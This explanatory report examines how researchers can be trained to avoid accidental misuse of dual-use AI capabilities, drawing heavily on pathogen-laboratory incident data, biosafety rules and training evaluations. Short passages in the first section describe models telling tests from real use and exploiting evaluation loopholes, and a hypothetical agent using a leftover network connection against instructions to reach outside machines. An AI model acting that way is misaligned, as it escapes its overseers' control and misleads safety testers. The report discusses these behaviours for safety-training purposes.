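# Training researchers to avoid accidental misuse of dual-use AI capabilities

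## What accidental misuse is and who the training is for

Some abilities of AI systems are dual-use, meaning that they serve legitimate work but could also cause serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them or help intruders exploit them, and a model that designs proteins can propose a medicine or a toxin. Researchers who build, test or apply these systems can do harm with them by mistake, and safety training is one way to make that less likely. Most of the experience that AI research can draw on comes from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which have trained their staff to prevent accidents for decades.

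### Accident, misuse and misalignment

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that serves legitimate work and could also cause serious harm. The best-known official definition applies to whole models rather than individual capabilities. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, and covers large general-purpose models that perform well at seriously risky tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of these tasks include helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, such as filters, refusals and monitoring, to limit what it will do. The definition covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers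 inside a model), but the institute acknowledges that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models.

Capabilities are the more useful focus for training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a drug discovery model that was useful and hazardous because of the same ability. Its users reversed the objective from minimising toxicity to maximising it, and within hours the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

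Accidental misuse is harm, or exposure to harm, that researchers cause through error, ignorance or a false assumption, without intending any harm. In a laboratory, exposure means contact with a pathogen or toxin that could cause illness. In AI research, it means contact between a hazardous capability and people or systems outside the experiment.

"Accidental misuse" may sound odd, because writers on AI policy usually reserve "misuse" for deliberate acts. The AI Safety Institute defines misuse risk that way and leaves accidents out of its guidelines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, pointed out this omission in MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but the next draft kept the same scope. Biologists are more used to treating accidents and deliberate acts together. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern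 of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write of biological knowledge that people could misuse "intentionally or inadvertently". The field also distinguishes biosafety, which deals with accidents in legitimate research, from biosecurity, which deals with deliberate or unauthorised acts. Even so, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reports in its summary *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that most work on AI and biology has concerned intentional misuse.

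A third possibility is that the AI system itself acts against instructions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, calls this misalignment, which it defines as the system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. The paper distinguishes misalignment from misuse, where a user intends the harm; mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will cause harm; and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault. Accidental misuse has no separate category because the paper's "mistakes" category covers errors by the AI system, not the researcher errors that a training course addresses.

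Real cases can mix these categories, as Shah and colleagues say of their own. Suppose a researcher accidentally leaves a network connection open. An AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) uses the connection against its instructions, and a criminal later finds and uses the tools the agent left behind. The incident combines an accident by the researcher, a misaligned act by the agent and deliberate misuse by the criminal. Training mainly addresses the researcher's mistake.

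Shah and colleagues also argue that accidents are less of a worry because, where there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can cut the risk drastically. They say such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, so they leave AI mistakes out of their paper. The argument is reasonable for industries that have those practices but weaker for research groups that have yet to adopt them, so if anything it supports teaching them. GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, some of them in under-resourced laboratories or working as hobbyists with no biosafety support.

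### Builders, testers and users

Builders train models, assemble the data and decide what to publish. There are many of them, spread across many countries. Chan and colleagues cite analysts who counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The analysts examined 57 leading tools closely. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, and they found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how freely people could obtain it. This is roughly what one would expect if few developers consider the hazard when deciding how to release their tools.

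The simplest accident for a team that builds a dataset or model is to publish it without realizing what it makes possible. This sometimes happens even when the team has taken a precaution. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Those researchers were deliberately studying the safeguard, but a team that published a similar model in the belief that filtering had made it safe would be acting on a false assumption.

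A release can enable harm without including a finished tool. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish product hazards (software that anyone can use for harm as is) from data hazards (detailed information, code or models that a moderately skilled person could turn to harm) and attention hazards (drawing notice to a harmful idea). They add that two pieces of research that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so a researcher cannot always judge a release in isolation. Their concern was malicious use, but the researchers in their cases usually mean no harm, so the exposure is accidental even when someone later exploits it on purpose.

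Testers measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards off. Shah and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind checks for dangerous capabilities with no mitigations in place because the results determine whether the model needs any. The AI Safety Institute likewise suggests that developers consider giving vetted outside researchers access to models with fewer safeguards. In a common security test, the model tries to break into a practice computer inside an evaluation environment, a closed computer system set up for the purpose.

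Now suppose the system is not closed. The tester took it over from a colleague who said it had no internet access, but it still has one outside connection, perhaps to a server that supplies software updates. The model finds the connection and starts working on a machine that belongs to somebody else. The tester did nothing reckless by the ordinary standards of office computing.

Testers can also err by wrongly declaring a model safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer who trusts a test that missed such a capability then releases a hazard unknowingly.

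Users of capable models in biology, chemistry or security work typically cause accidents by following an AI-generated protocol without noticing that it is dangerous. For example, a chemist might rinse a vessel with acid, as the protocol directs, and empty the rinse into a waste bottle that already holds bleach. Each step is routine, but together they release chlorine gas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the same pattern in automated laboratories, where an AI system may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence.

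The model itself may miss the problem. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and none passed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. They warn that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe output. Those models are now old, so the exact figure should carry little weight. But *LABSHIELD* (2026), which tested 33 models that work with both images and text, still found widespread weaknesses, and the models that were worse at recognising hazards also planned less safely.

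The users are also changing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in bioscience can perform at or above expert level with a language model's help. Chan and colleagues report that novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. These tasks were all done on a computer, and the evidence for laboratory work is weaker. In a randomised study of 153 people, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Still, someone who can now design an experiment that once required years of training may not have learned the caution that came with that training.

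### Why training ranks low among controls

Safety professionals start with a ranking called the hierarchy of controls, not with training. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists its five levels from most to least effective. The examples below apply the hierarchy to the two kinds of research.

| Level | In a pathogen laboratory | In AI research |
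|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Drop the experiment | Do not build the capability, or do not run the test |
| Substitution: use something safer | Work with a weakened strain | Test on a harmless task that needs similar skills |
| Engineering controls: put a barrier in the way | Safety cabinet | Blocked network connection |
| Administrative controls: set rules and train | Training, limited access | Training, limited access |
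| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirator | No close equivalent |

Training sits in the fourth row because, according to CDC, the upper three levels control exposure without much human interaction, whereas rules, training and protective equipment "require significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". Blocking a connection works even when the tester is tired, new or in a hurry and might forget to check it despite being trained to. King applies the same principle to AI-run laboratories and wants safety interlocks, the devices that stop a machine in a dangerous state, to be physically beyond the reach of even the most capable AI planner.

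Training is still necessary despite its low rank in the hierarchy, because someone has to choose the barrier, set it up and notice when it fails. CDC tells employers to train workers and supervisors to use whatever controls they select. In the tester's accident above, everyone believed in a barrier that didn't exist, and only someone who knew how to check would have found out. CDC also notes that elimination and substitution work best at the design stage, when changes are simplest and cheapest. A researcher who can recognise a hazard in a project plan can still use these controls, rather than discovering it halfway through the work and being left mostly with lower-ranked ones.

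### Judging whether training works

Training can succeed by one measure and fail by another. In 1959, Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, proposed a scheme that trainers still use to evaluate training at four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results.

A course that teaches testers to confirm that an evaluation environment is closed can be assessed on reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Reaction is what the testers thought of the course, usually taken from a questionnaire on the day. Learning is what they can do at the end that they could not do before, such as finding an open connection that the instructor has planted in a practice system. Behaviour is what they do back at work, such as whether they still check before each run three months later, when a deadline is close. Results are the outcomes the course was meant to produce, in this case fewer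 hazardous models reaching outside systems.

Evidence is harder to collect at each successive level. A questionnaire is easy to run, but observing behaviour takes time and the staff's consent, and results can take years to appear when the accident is rare. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. People can enjoy a course and learn little, or learn the check thoroughly and skip it under pressure. A claim that training "works" therefore means little without knowing which level was measured.

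### How far the laboratory comparison goes

The idea of borrowing from biosafety dates back to at least 2019, when Ovadya and Whittlestone listed biosafety's main parts for machine-learning researchers: written procedures, a safety officer, training, buildings designed for safety, outside audits and graded safety levels. They also cautioned that having such norms in a field doesn't prove that people widely follow them or that the norms do more good than harm.

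The comparison is useful because the two settings are alike in three ways. First, the hazard is invisible in both, since nobody can see a virus in the air or tell what a model can do by looking at its file. Second, the staff are skilled and used to relying on their own judgement, so a course for them has to do more than recite rules. Third, severe events are rare. Laboratory accidents are frequent but usually minor, according to GovAI, so a team can work for years without seeing the outcome its training is meant to prevent.

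One practical difference is that a released AI model is harder to contain than a spilled culture. A spill is in one room, which staff can close off and disinfect, while software can be copied instantly. The AI Safety Institute warns that once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are widely available, the options for withdrawing them are severely limited. Ovadya and Whittlestone compare growing access to a ratchet that generally cannot turn back. Hazardous information is hard to contain for the same reason. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that an interlock on a laboratory robot cannot stop a harmful protocol from getting out, because people can read the protocol without the robot. Part of pathogen workers' training covers what to do after a spill. AI researchers need similar training, but a response can undo much less after a public release,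 so the decision to release matters more.

An AI agent also acts by itself, unlike a virus, which does not search a researcher's glove for holes. To finish a task, an agent may try one route after another, faster than anyone can watch, so the person in charge has to foresee routes that no human colleague would think of taking.

Finally, the hazard changes faster in AI research than in a pathogen laboratory. Ebola is handled at the highest biosafety level, and what a technician learned about that level's procedures five years ago is still largely true. Developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and a test that was harmless with last year's model may be hazardous with this year's. Pannu and colleagues make a related case against judging biological AI by lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow but adapt poorly to new technology and can give an unwarranted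 sense of security. Refresher training, which staff in a pathogen laboratory repeat at set intervals, mainly counters forgetting, but in AI research some of what staff remember may also have become wrong.

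## How laboratory exposures happen and what workers are taught to prevent them

Most exposures in pathogen laboratories begin with everyday events, such as a needle slipping or a technician opening a culture dish on an ordinary bench, believing the bacteria in it are harmless. This section covers the causes first because each part of a pathogen worker's training addresses one or more of them.

### Causes of accidents worldwide

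Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, analysed 250 reports from 2000 to 2024 describing 712 infections caught through laboratory work. Needlestick injuries and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment were major risk factors in both research laboratories and clinical ones, which test patients' samples. Research laboratories also frequently reported inadequate decontamination, while clinical laboratory staff often mishandled samples. Research laboratories reported 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories 227 infections and five deaths. These totals can't show which setting is more dangerous because they aren't adjusted for the number of people working in each. Dhawan and colleagues also warn that most causes of laboratory infections are unknown or under-reported.

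When the cause of a laboratory incident is known, it is usually something a person did. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite a study in which 69.3% of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 involved procedural errors by staff. Some error is unavoidable. In experiments that used fluorescent tracers to reveal mistakes, people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending on their experience. At the upper rate, someone who performs 300 steps in a day would make about eight errors.

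Few of those errors hurt anyone, and the consequences of those that do vary widely. In *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 incidents worldwide. They counted 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of five or more cases, and looked for factors associated with each. An odds ratio of 4 means that the odds of an outcome are four times as high in one group as in a comparison group. Deaths depended heavily on the pathogen, with odds ratios of 32.4 for the most dangerous category, which includes Ebola virus, and 189.9 for prions, the infectious proteins that cause fatal brain disease. Outbreaks depended more on how and where people were working.

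The strongest predictor of an outbreak was failure to fully inactivate a pathogen before handling it. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*, a news report on the study, gives an odds ratio of 99.8 for this failure, compared with 5.9 for leaks of wastewater or infectious aerosols and 4.4 for poor decontamination or waste handling. Failed inactivation was also the type of accident most strongly linked with deaths, at 148.2 times the odds for a needlestick. Ratios this large often come from small groups, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Dhawan and colleagues attribute deaths mainly to the virulence of the organism, while CIDRAP reports that the type of accident was the biggest factor. The difference matters for training because trainers can teach people to inactivate samples properly but can't change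 an organism's virulence.

Laboratory staff inactivate, or kill, a pathogen with heat or chemicals so that colleagues can work on the remains in a less protected room. If some of it survives, those colleagues handle live material with few precautions and no reason to suspect it. Garbuglia and colleagues describe how CDC staff failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly in 2014. The same year, a CDC influenza laboratory contaminated a mild strain with the highly dangerous H5N1 strain and shipped it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake only after the culture arrived. In 2019, a similar failure in Lanzhou, China, infected people far beyond the laboratory. Expired disinfectant let *Brucella* bacteria escape as an aerosol, and by the end of November 2020 the city's health commission had counted 10,528 cases.

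Microbiologists and technicians appeared more often in incidents that killed someone, whereas clinicians, researchers, students and routine laboratory workers appeared more often in incidents that became outbreaks. An earlier poster by several of the same researchers, *Modeling the risk of inadvertent laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-gnum and colleagues, 2025), covered 487 incidents since 2000 and also linked students to large outbreaks (odds ratio 4.0) and microbiologists to deaths (odds ratio 44.4). The poster is weak confirmation because the two datasets overlap and its estimates were imprecise.

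The data contain only incidents, so they show what kind of accident each group tends to be involved in, not how often each group has one. They therefore do not show that students are careless. Part of the pattern may reflect how work is assigned. It still gives trainers a reason to include students and visiting clinicians, who might otherwise seem like marginal users of the laboratory.

### What Canada's mandatory reports add

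Journal reports probably overrepresent dramatic accidents. Canada has a better record of ordinary ones because it makes reporting compulsory. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier et al., 2024) explains that laboratories need a federal licence to work with regulated pathogens and toxins and must report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada. The duty covers pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4. Group 2 pathogens rarely cause serious disease, group 3 pathogens can kill but may be treatable, and group 4 pathogens can kill and usually have no treatment. Group 1 organisms, which do not make healthy adults ill, are exempt.

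The agency has run the system, called Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, since December 2015. After an exposure, the laboratory files a standard form through a web portal without delay, and agency staff check it. The laboratory then investigates and files a follow-up report on the root causes and corrective actions. Licensed laboratories must also keep an internal record of all incidents, which inspectors compare with the reports the agency received. Despite these checks, the agency has been unable to establish how much goes unreported.

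Canadian laboratories reported 71 confirmed exposures in 2024, affecting 132 people, with one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. The root causes below are from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). The percentages add up to more than 100 because laboratories cited an average of 2.35 causes per exposure.

| Root cause | What it covers | Exposures citing it |
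|---|---|---|
| Human factors | Cutting a corner, a mistake, a lapse of concentration | 44 (62.0%) |
| Standard operating procedures | Written procedures that were missing, wrong for the task or not followed correctly | 27 (38.0%) |
| Equipment | Failure, poor quality control, wrong equipment for the purpose | 24 (33.8%) |
| Training | No training, unsuitable training, staff not proficient | 23 (32.4%) |
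| Management and oversight | Weak supervision, auditing or risk assessment | 20 (28.2%) |
| Communication | Absent or unclear communication | 18 (25.4%) |
| Other | For example, an animal's unpredictable movement | 11 (15.5%) |

According to Balbontin and colleagues, the form counts managers' decisions as human factors, such as allowing too little time to do a job safely, so the 62% of exposures in the top row were not necessarily all caused by careless workers. Human factors rose from around 10% of all cited causes in the system's early days to around 25% in later years, with the largest jump in 2018, when the agency added examples of human factors to the form. Some of the increase may therefore reflect people recognising the category rather than making more mistakes.

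The categories also overlap. Departing from a written procedure can count as a human factor, a procedure problem or both. An investigator who sees an untrained person make a slip might cite human factors and not mention training. The 32.4% for training is therefore a rough guide to how many exposures better training might have prevented. Some exposures in other rows might belong under training, while more training would do little for a technician who has too little time.

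In the written descriptions, Tran and colleagues found that exposures often happened when staff opened or examined culture plates on an open bench without knowing that the plates held a higher-risk pathogen. Most sharps injuries came from broken glass or from needles, for instance during recapping. Staff usually wore gloves and laboratory coats but were less consistent about masks and eye protection. Technicians and technologists made up 76.5% of the people affected and students 9.8%. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, found that most people affected in nine incidents that led to infections had years of experience with pathogens, so inexperience alone does not explain the incidents.

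Very few exposures make anyone ill. From 2016 to 2023, Canadian laboratories reported 366 exposures, 12 of which led to confirmed infections. Four of those 12 reports lacked usable information on causes or circumstances, which left eight infections to compare with 354 exposures that caused none. The odds of infection were 4.53 times as high when protective equipment had failed or was inadequate for the task. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only eight infections. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 19.28, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Half of the infections happened even though the protective equipment was adequate.

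Human factors appeared in 75% of the infections but did not significantly predict infection. The analysis compared exposures that led to infection with exposures that did not, and human factors are common in all kinds of exposures. They may do most of their harm by causing exposures, while protective equipment affects what happens after exposure.

The largest incident in this group occurred in 2018, when staff examined a clinical sample on an open bench without suspecting that it contained *Brucella canis*, a bacterium that normally infects dogs. The incident exposed 17 staff members, possibly through the air, and one later developed antibodies, which indicate infection. The laboratory's report cited standard operating procedures as a root cause and recorded problems with the procedure and the protective equipment. A biological safety cabinet, which draws air away from the worker, would probably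 have protected everyone in the room. Staff had no reason to use one because they thought the sample was safe, and the same false assumption makes failed inactivation so dangerous.

### How a worker trains for a high-containment laboratory

Laboratories also have biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, which describe the building and working practices rather than the organism. At level 3, staff enter through double doors, filters clean the air, and the pressure is lower inside than outside so that air flows inwards. Staff should be trained before they work in such a laboratory.

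*Biosafety and biosecurity capacity building* (Muriithi, Bundi and colleagues, 2018) describes a training programme that Nagasaki University's Institute of Tropical Medicine and the Kenya Medical Research Institute (KEMRI) started in 2007 for new users of their level 3 laboratory in Kenya. By its tenth year, the programme had trained 115 people. Its core is an annual three-day workshop, usually for about a dozen people who already know basic microbiology.

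Trainers begin the induction with a quiz or survey to find out what people already know. Lectures then cover how past laboratory infections happened, how to match precautions to an organism, and how this laboratory works. Trainees also learn a fixed series of checks to make before entry. They confirm that a protective suit is available, record the reading on a pressure gauge in the machine room, and check the suit's settings in the anteroom. By reading the gauge before going in, a worker can discover that a barrier has failed before depending on it. The induction mainly addresses the causes in Canada's list that involve procedures and equipment.

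Trainees next learn about the hazards of specific agents from researchers who study organisms of biosafety interest. The module on dangerous bacteria originally covered only anthrax, but by 2017 it included a range of risk group 3 organisms. This step addresses ignorance about what a sample may contain, which was the problem in the *Brucella canis* case. It is particularly useful in Kenya, where outbreaks are so frequent that a routine sample can easily contain something unexpected. The course also covers disinfection and waste treatment, which research laboratories worldwide often get wrong.

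Almost half of the workshop is supervised practice. Trainers demonstrate each task, then trainees do it in three or four groups, each with one or two trainers. Trainees put on and take off protective equipment, enter the laboratory, use the safety cabinet, the autoclave (a steam steriliser) and the centrifuge, handle and dispose of samples, and leave in the correct order. In 2012, the organisers added a separate demonstration of putting on and removing protective equipment. This practice addresses slips, sample-handling errors and misuse of protective equipment, which lectures can do little to prevent.

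An experienced user then mentors trainees who will work in the level 3 laboratory. The trainee either watches the mentor carry out an experiment or does the work while the mentor watches, depending on the trainee's experience and the experiment's complexity. The mentor follows a checklist of core safety practices, and mentoring continues until the trainee can work independently, with no fixed number of hours. This is close to a sign-off, in which a supervisor watches someone work and records a judgement that they may do a hazardous task alone. Mentoring addresses lack of proficiency and weak supervision.

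The programme added a practical test in 2015. The written test could not serve the same purpose, because its usual pass mark is 70%. A trainee can get 11 of the 38 multiple-choice questions wrong and still pass, perhaps including the one on removing contaminated gloves.

In emergency drills, workers practise responding to a needlestick, a spill or an alarm, to reduce delay and confusion while there may still be time to prevent an infection. Balbontin and colleagues report that 82% of the 781 people exposed in Canada between 2016 and 2022 had a consultation, first aid or preventive treatment within seven days. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* recounts a 2009 US case in which a researcher died of plague caught in a laboratory, and 92 colleagues and other contacts needed preventive antibiotics. To respond quickly, people need to know where the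 equipment is and whom to call, but Garbuglia and colleagues cite survey evidence that only 12.7% of young researchers were familiar with emergency safety equipment. The published outline of the Kenyan programme lists no separate drill, which is a notable gap.

As a refresher, previously trained users in Kenya repeat every session of the workshop except the evaluations. They also have refresher training before a new study begins, and return to mentoring if the scope of their work changes. Exempting them from the evaluations saves time, but an experienced worker who has slipped into a bad habit could attend every year without anyone testing for it.

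Finally, everyone trained for the level 3 laboratory meets once a month to discuss accidents, other incidents and changes to procedures. These meetings address communication and oversight. The biosafety officer also uses them to warn staff early about mechanical faults and explain what to do if one occurs during work. In Canada, equipment-related exposures most commonly involved faulty fan motors in safety cabinets and problems with tubing. A worker who has heard about faulty fan motors is more likely to check that air is flowing before opening a culture.

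The workshop started with nine modules, mostly about operating the laboratory. After two years the organisers expanded it because they saw that trainees needed more teaching on basic principles. The 2010 trainees complained that it covered too much, so the organisers cut it to 11 modules. By 2018 it had grown to 13, including new material on waste, transporting samples and working safely at biosafety level 2, where most of the trainees work.

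### What the law requires

In the United States, the strictest training rules cover select agents, a government list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. *§ 73.15 Training*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires registered laboratories to train people in biosafety, containment, security and incident response. The training must suit the person's needs, their work and the risks of the agents. Approved workers must complete it before entering an area that holds select agents or within 12 months of approval, whichever comes first. Escorted visitors also need training before entry. Approved workers need a refresher every year, and whenever the laboratory significantly amends its safety, security or incident response plans. Laboratories must record who received what training, when, and how the laboratory verified that the person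 understood it.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance for Select Agent Regulation Training Requirements* adds that training must be specific to the site. Changes such as a new project with new agents or protocols, or a renovation that alters safety procedures, call for an extra refresher. The annual refresher can be a review of the initial material plus any changes. The guidance lists slide presentations, reading procedures and online self-study among the training methods. A laboratory could apparently comply without anyone watching the trainee handle a sample, because the rule requires proof of understanding rather than of skill.

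US rules on blood-borne pathogens go further for some laboratories, making something close to the Kenyan mentoring requirement a legal duty. The OSHA Compliance Manual's *Employee information and training* (2010) explains that anyone whose job may expose them to blood or other infectious material must be trained at the start, every year, and again when changes to tasks or procedures affect exposure. For laboratories that research HIV or hepatitis B, *29 CFR 1910.1030(g)(2)(i)* adds another requirement. Before people work with either virus, the employer must make sure that they have experience handling human pathogens or tissue cultures and can demonstrate proficiency in standard techniques and the laboratory's own procedures.

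These duties depend on which organisms a laboratory holds, and the list of regulated organisms changes. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025), the government removed five agents from the select agent list on 16 January 2025, including *Brucella abortus*, *Brucella melitensis* and *Brucella suis*. A laboratory that holds no other listed agent no longer has to follow the select agent training rule. *Brucella melitensis* remains hazardous, though, and was one of the three organisms most often involved in exposures in Canada's 2024 reports.

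In the Federal Register (2024), the US health department proposed extending select agent training to people who routinely work near the laboratories but are not approved to enter them, and to administrative and oversight staff. Congress had already called for this change. When the government finalised the new select agent list, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* described further biosafety rules as still under deliberation. As of August 2026, the training rule had not changed since 2017.

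The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, may replace its current guidelines with a broader policy. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page describes the draft, which was released in August 2026 and open for comment until 19 October. The current guidelines apply to NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the new policy would also cover toxins, prions and unmodified pathogens that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). At biosafety level 2, institutions must currently notify NIH immediately of any overt exposure, but under the draft they would report it only in certain cases, such as when someone needed treatment specific to the agent. Institutions would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including minor ones that never go to NIH. This would give trainers many more real examples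 to teach from, though some staff may be less willing to report a mistake that will appear online. NIH also plans to move some material from the guidelines into supplementary resources. Its *Request for Comment* gives the example of training for research with dangerous influenza viruses.

Canada regulates laboratories through licences. Balbontin and colleagues explain that the *Canadian Biosafety Standard* sets minimum requirements for containment, working practices and testing in laboratories that handle pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4, and that inspectors check compliance. Laboratories must also report and investigate each exposure and state what they will do about it. Their corrective actions often include more training, as they did after both of the incidents between 2016 and 2022 that laboratories rated as major.

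The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* gives advice, not binding rules. Muriithi and colleagues took most of the Kenyan course content from its 2004 edition, which covers the containment principles and working practices that prevent unintentional exposure. Garbuglia and colleagues note that that edition particularly emphasised risk assessment to protect staff and the community, and that the 2020 edition added recommendations on biosecurity. Such advice may be the only standard available to many laboratories. Of the 34 African countries that report at least one level 3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks, covers staff training, but few laboratories use it and not every country requires certification for a licence.

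## How far training has reduced unsafe practice and exposures

The training rules in the United States and Canada are based on the assumption that trained people have fewer accidents. Researchers have good evidence that training raises test scores and changes some habits. Far fewer have counted exposures, mostly in hospitals rather than research laboratories. Most studies therefore do not measure results, the last of Kirkpatrick's four levels.

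### What trainees learn and remember

Laboratory staff usually know more at the end of a biosafety course than at the start. In Azerbaijan, a US-funded programme held annual biosafety and biosecurity refreshers at 12 laboratories. *Implementation and evaluation of a training program* (Johnson, Akhundova and colleagues, 2015) compared trainees' test scores at the start and end of each refresher. The median score rose from 30% to 75% among 97 trainees in 2013, and from 57% to 82% among 99 trainees in 2014.

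The 2014 trainees started 18 points below where the 2013 trainees had finished. This doesn't show that people forgot 18 of the 45 points they had gained, because only 53% of the 2014 trainees had also attended in 2013. If the returning trainees remembered everything and still scored around 75%, while the newcomers scored around 30%, as beginners had the year before, the median for the whole group would fall somewhere in between, so 57% would not be surprising. The median could also be about 57% if the returning trainees had forgotten a third of what they learned and the newcomers had picked up a good deal from coworkers, which Johnson and colleagues think possible. Separate scores for the 50 or so returning trainees would show how much they forgot, but the published figures combine everyone.

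The gains within each year also need some caution. The programme had no comparison group, and trainees took the same test before and after training, so scores may have risen partly because they had already seen the questions. Most questions were multiple choice, so they did not test practical skill. One trainee scored zero on the final test in 2013 because they could not read Azerbaijani. The organisers then offered a Russian version or read the questions aloud.

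In the programme's other courses, trainees' satisfaction was a poor guide to how much they had learned. About 97% of trainees thought the material would be useful in their daily work, and those on the epidemiology course were very satisfied with their trainers. Yet the veterinary staff on that course finished with a median score of 54.5%, below the pass mark of 70%.

### Whether people work more safely

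Between 2008 and 2014, the African Center for Integrated Laboratory Training in Johannesburg ran a five-day biosafety course 20 times for 402 people from 32 countries. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* (Shrivastava, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2015 survey that asked the participants about safety practices at their workplaces six months before and six months after the course. The share of positive answers rose from 50% to 84%.

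Only 81 people, from 22 countries, gave usable answers, and people whose laboratories had not improved may have been less inclined to reply. Some respondents were recalling events from seven years earlier. The evaluators did not test for statistical significance, and they counted "not applicable" as a positive answer. Laboratory managers made up 70% of the respondents, and many of them were in effect assessing their own work.

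The questions were mostly about policies, committees, staffing, funding and risk assessments. A laboratory can adopt a policy on needles without anyone handling a needle differently, so the results measure management more than work at the bench. Management still matters, because managers decide whether to buy safety cabinets. In laboratories that had no resources for safety before the course but received some afterwards, positive answers rose from 15% to 86%. In those that still had none afterwards, positive answers rose only from 13% to 53%. The comparison is partly circular, since one of the questions was about resources, but it fits the obstacles respondents reported, with 40 mentioning funding and 17 mentioning a lack of support from management.

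Watching people work gives better evidence than asking them. *Educational intervention on biosafety with hospital hygiene and cleaning workers* (Vasconcelos, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did both at a public hospital in Brazil. In a practical workshop, 106 cleaners rubbed their hands with a fluorescent gel and looked under ultraviolet light for the patches they had missed. They also practised putting on and removing protective equipment and spotted mistakes in staged scenes. Two researchers observed 12 randomly chosen cleaners before the workshop and a month after it. The number who washed their hands with soap and water before putting on protective equipment rose from five (41.7%) to nine (75.0%).

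That is a difference of four people in a study with no control group, and the cleaners may have behaved better because they noticed the observers. Some other changes were larger. Only one of the 12 removed the second glove correctly before the workshop, and all 12 did afterwards. Almost 90% of the cleaners had already been trained in protective equipment, but most of them only in theory. Practice seems to have taught them a technique that their earlier courses had not.

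All 106 cleaners also filled in a questionnaire about what they always did. Their answers were much more flattering than the observations.

| Practice | Cleaners who said they always did it, before and after | Cleaners seen doing it, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning hands after removing gloves | 86.8%, then 100% | 6 of 12, then 12 of 12 |
| Cleaning hands after removing a mask | 81.1%, then 100% | 0 of 12, then 9 of 12 |
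| Covering nose and mouth with the mask (observers also checked the chin) | 89.6%, then 100% | 7 of 12, then 10 of 12 |

The workshop appears to have improved both what people did and what they said, but judging by the questionnaire alone, there was little to improve. This is a good reason to discount the African results, which are based entirely on self-reports.

Aldhamy (2023), in *Knowledge, attitude and practice of infection prevention and control precautions among laboratory staff*, reviewed 34 studies and concluded that staff generally had good knowledge but poor practice. Ten of the 17 studies that examined knowledge rated it as good. In one Nigerian study, 86.6% of staff used gloves but only 43.9% washed their hands properly. In a study from Pakistan, 80.3% of 208 participants put the caps back on used needles, a common cause of needlestick injuries.

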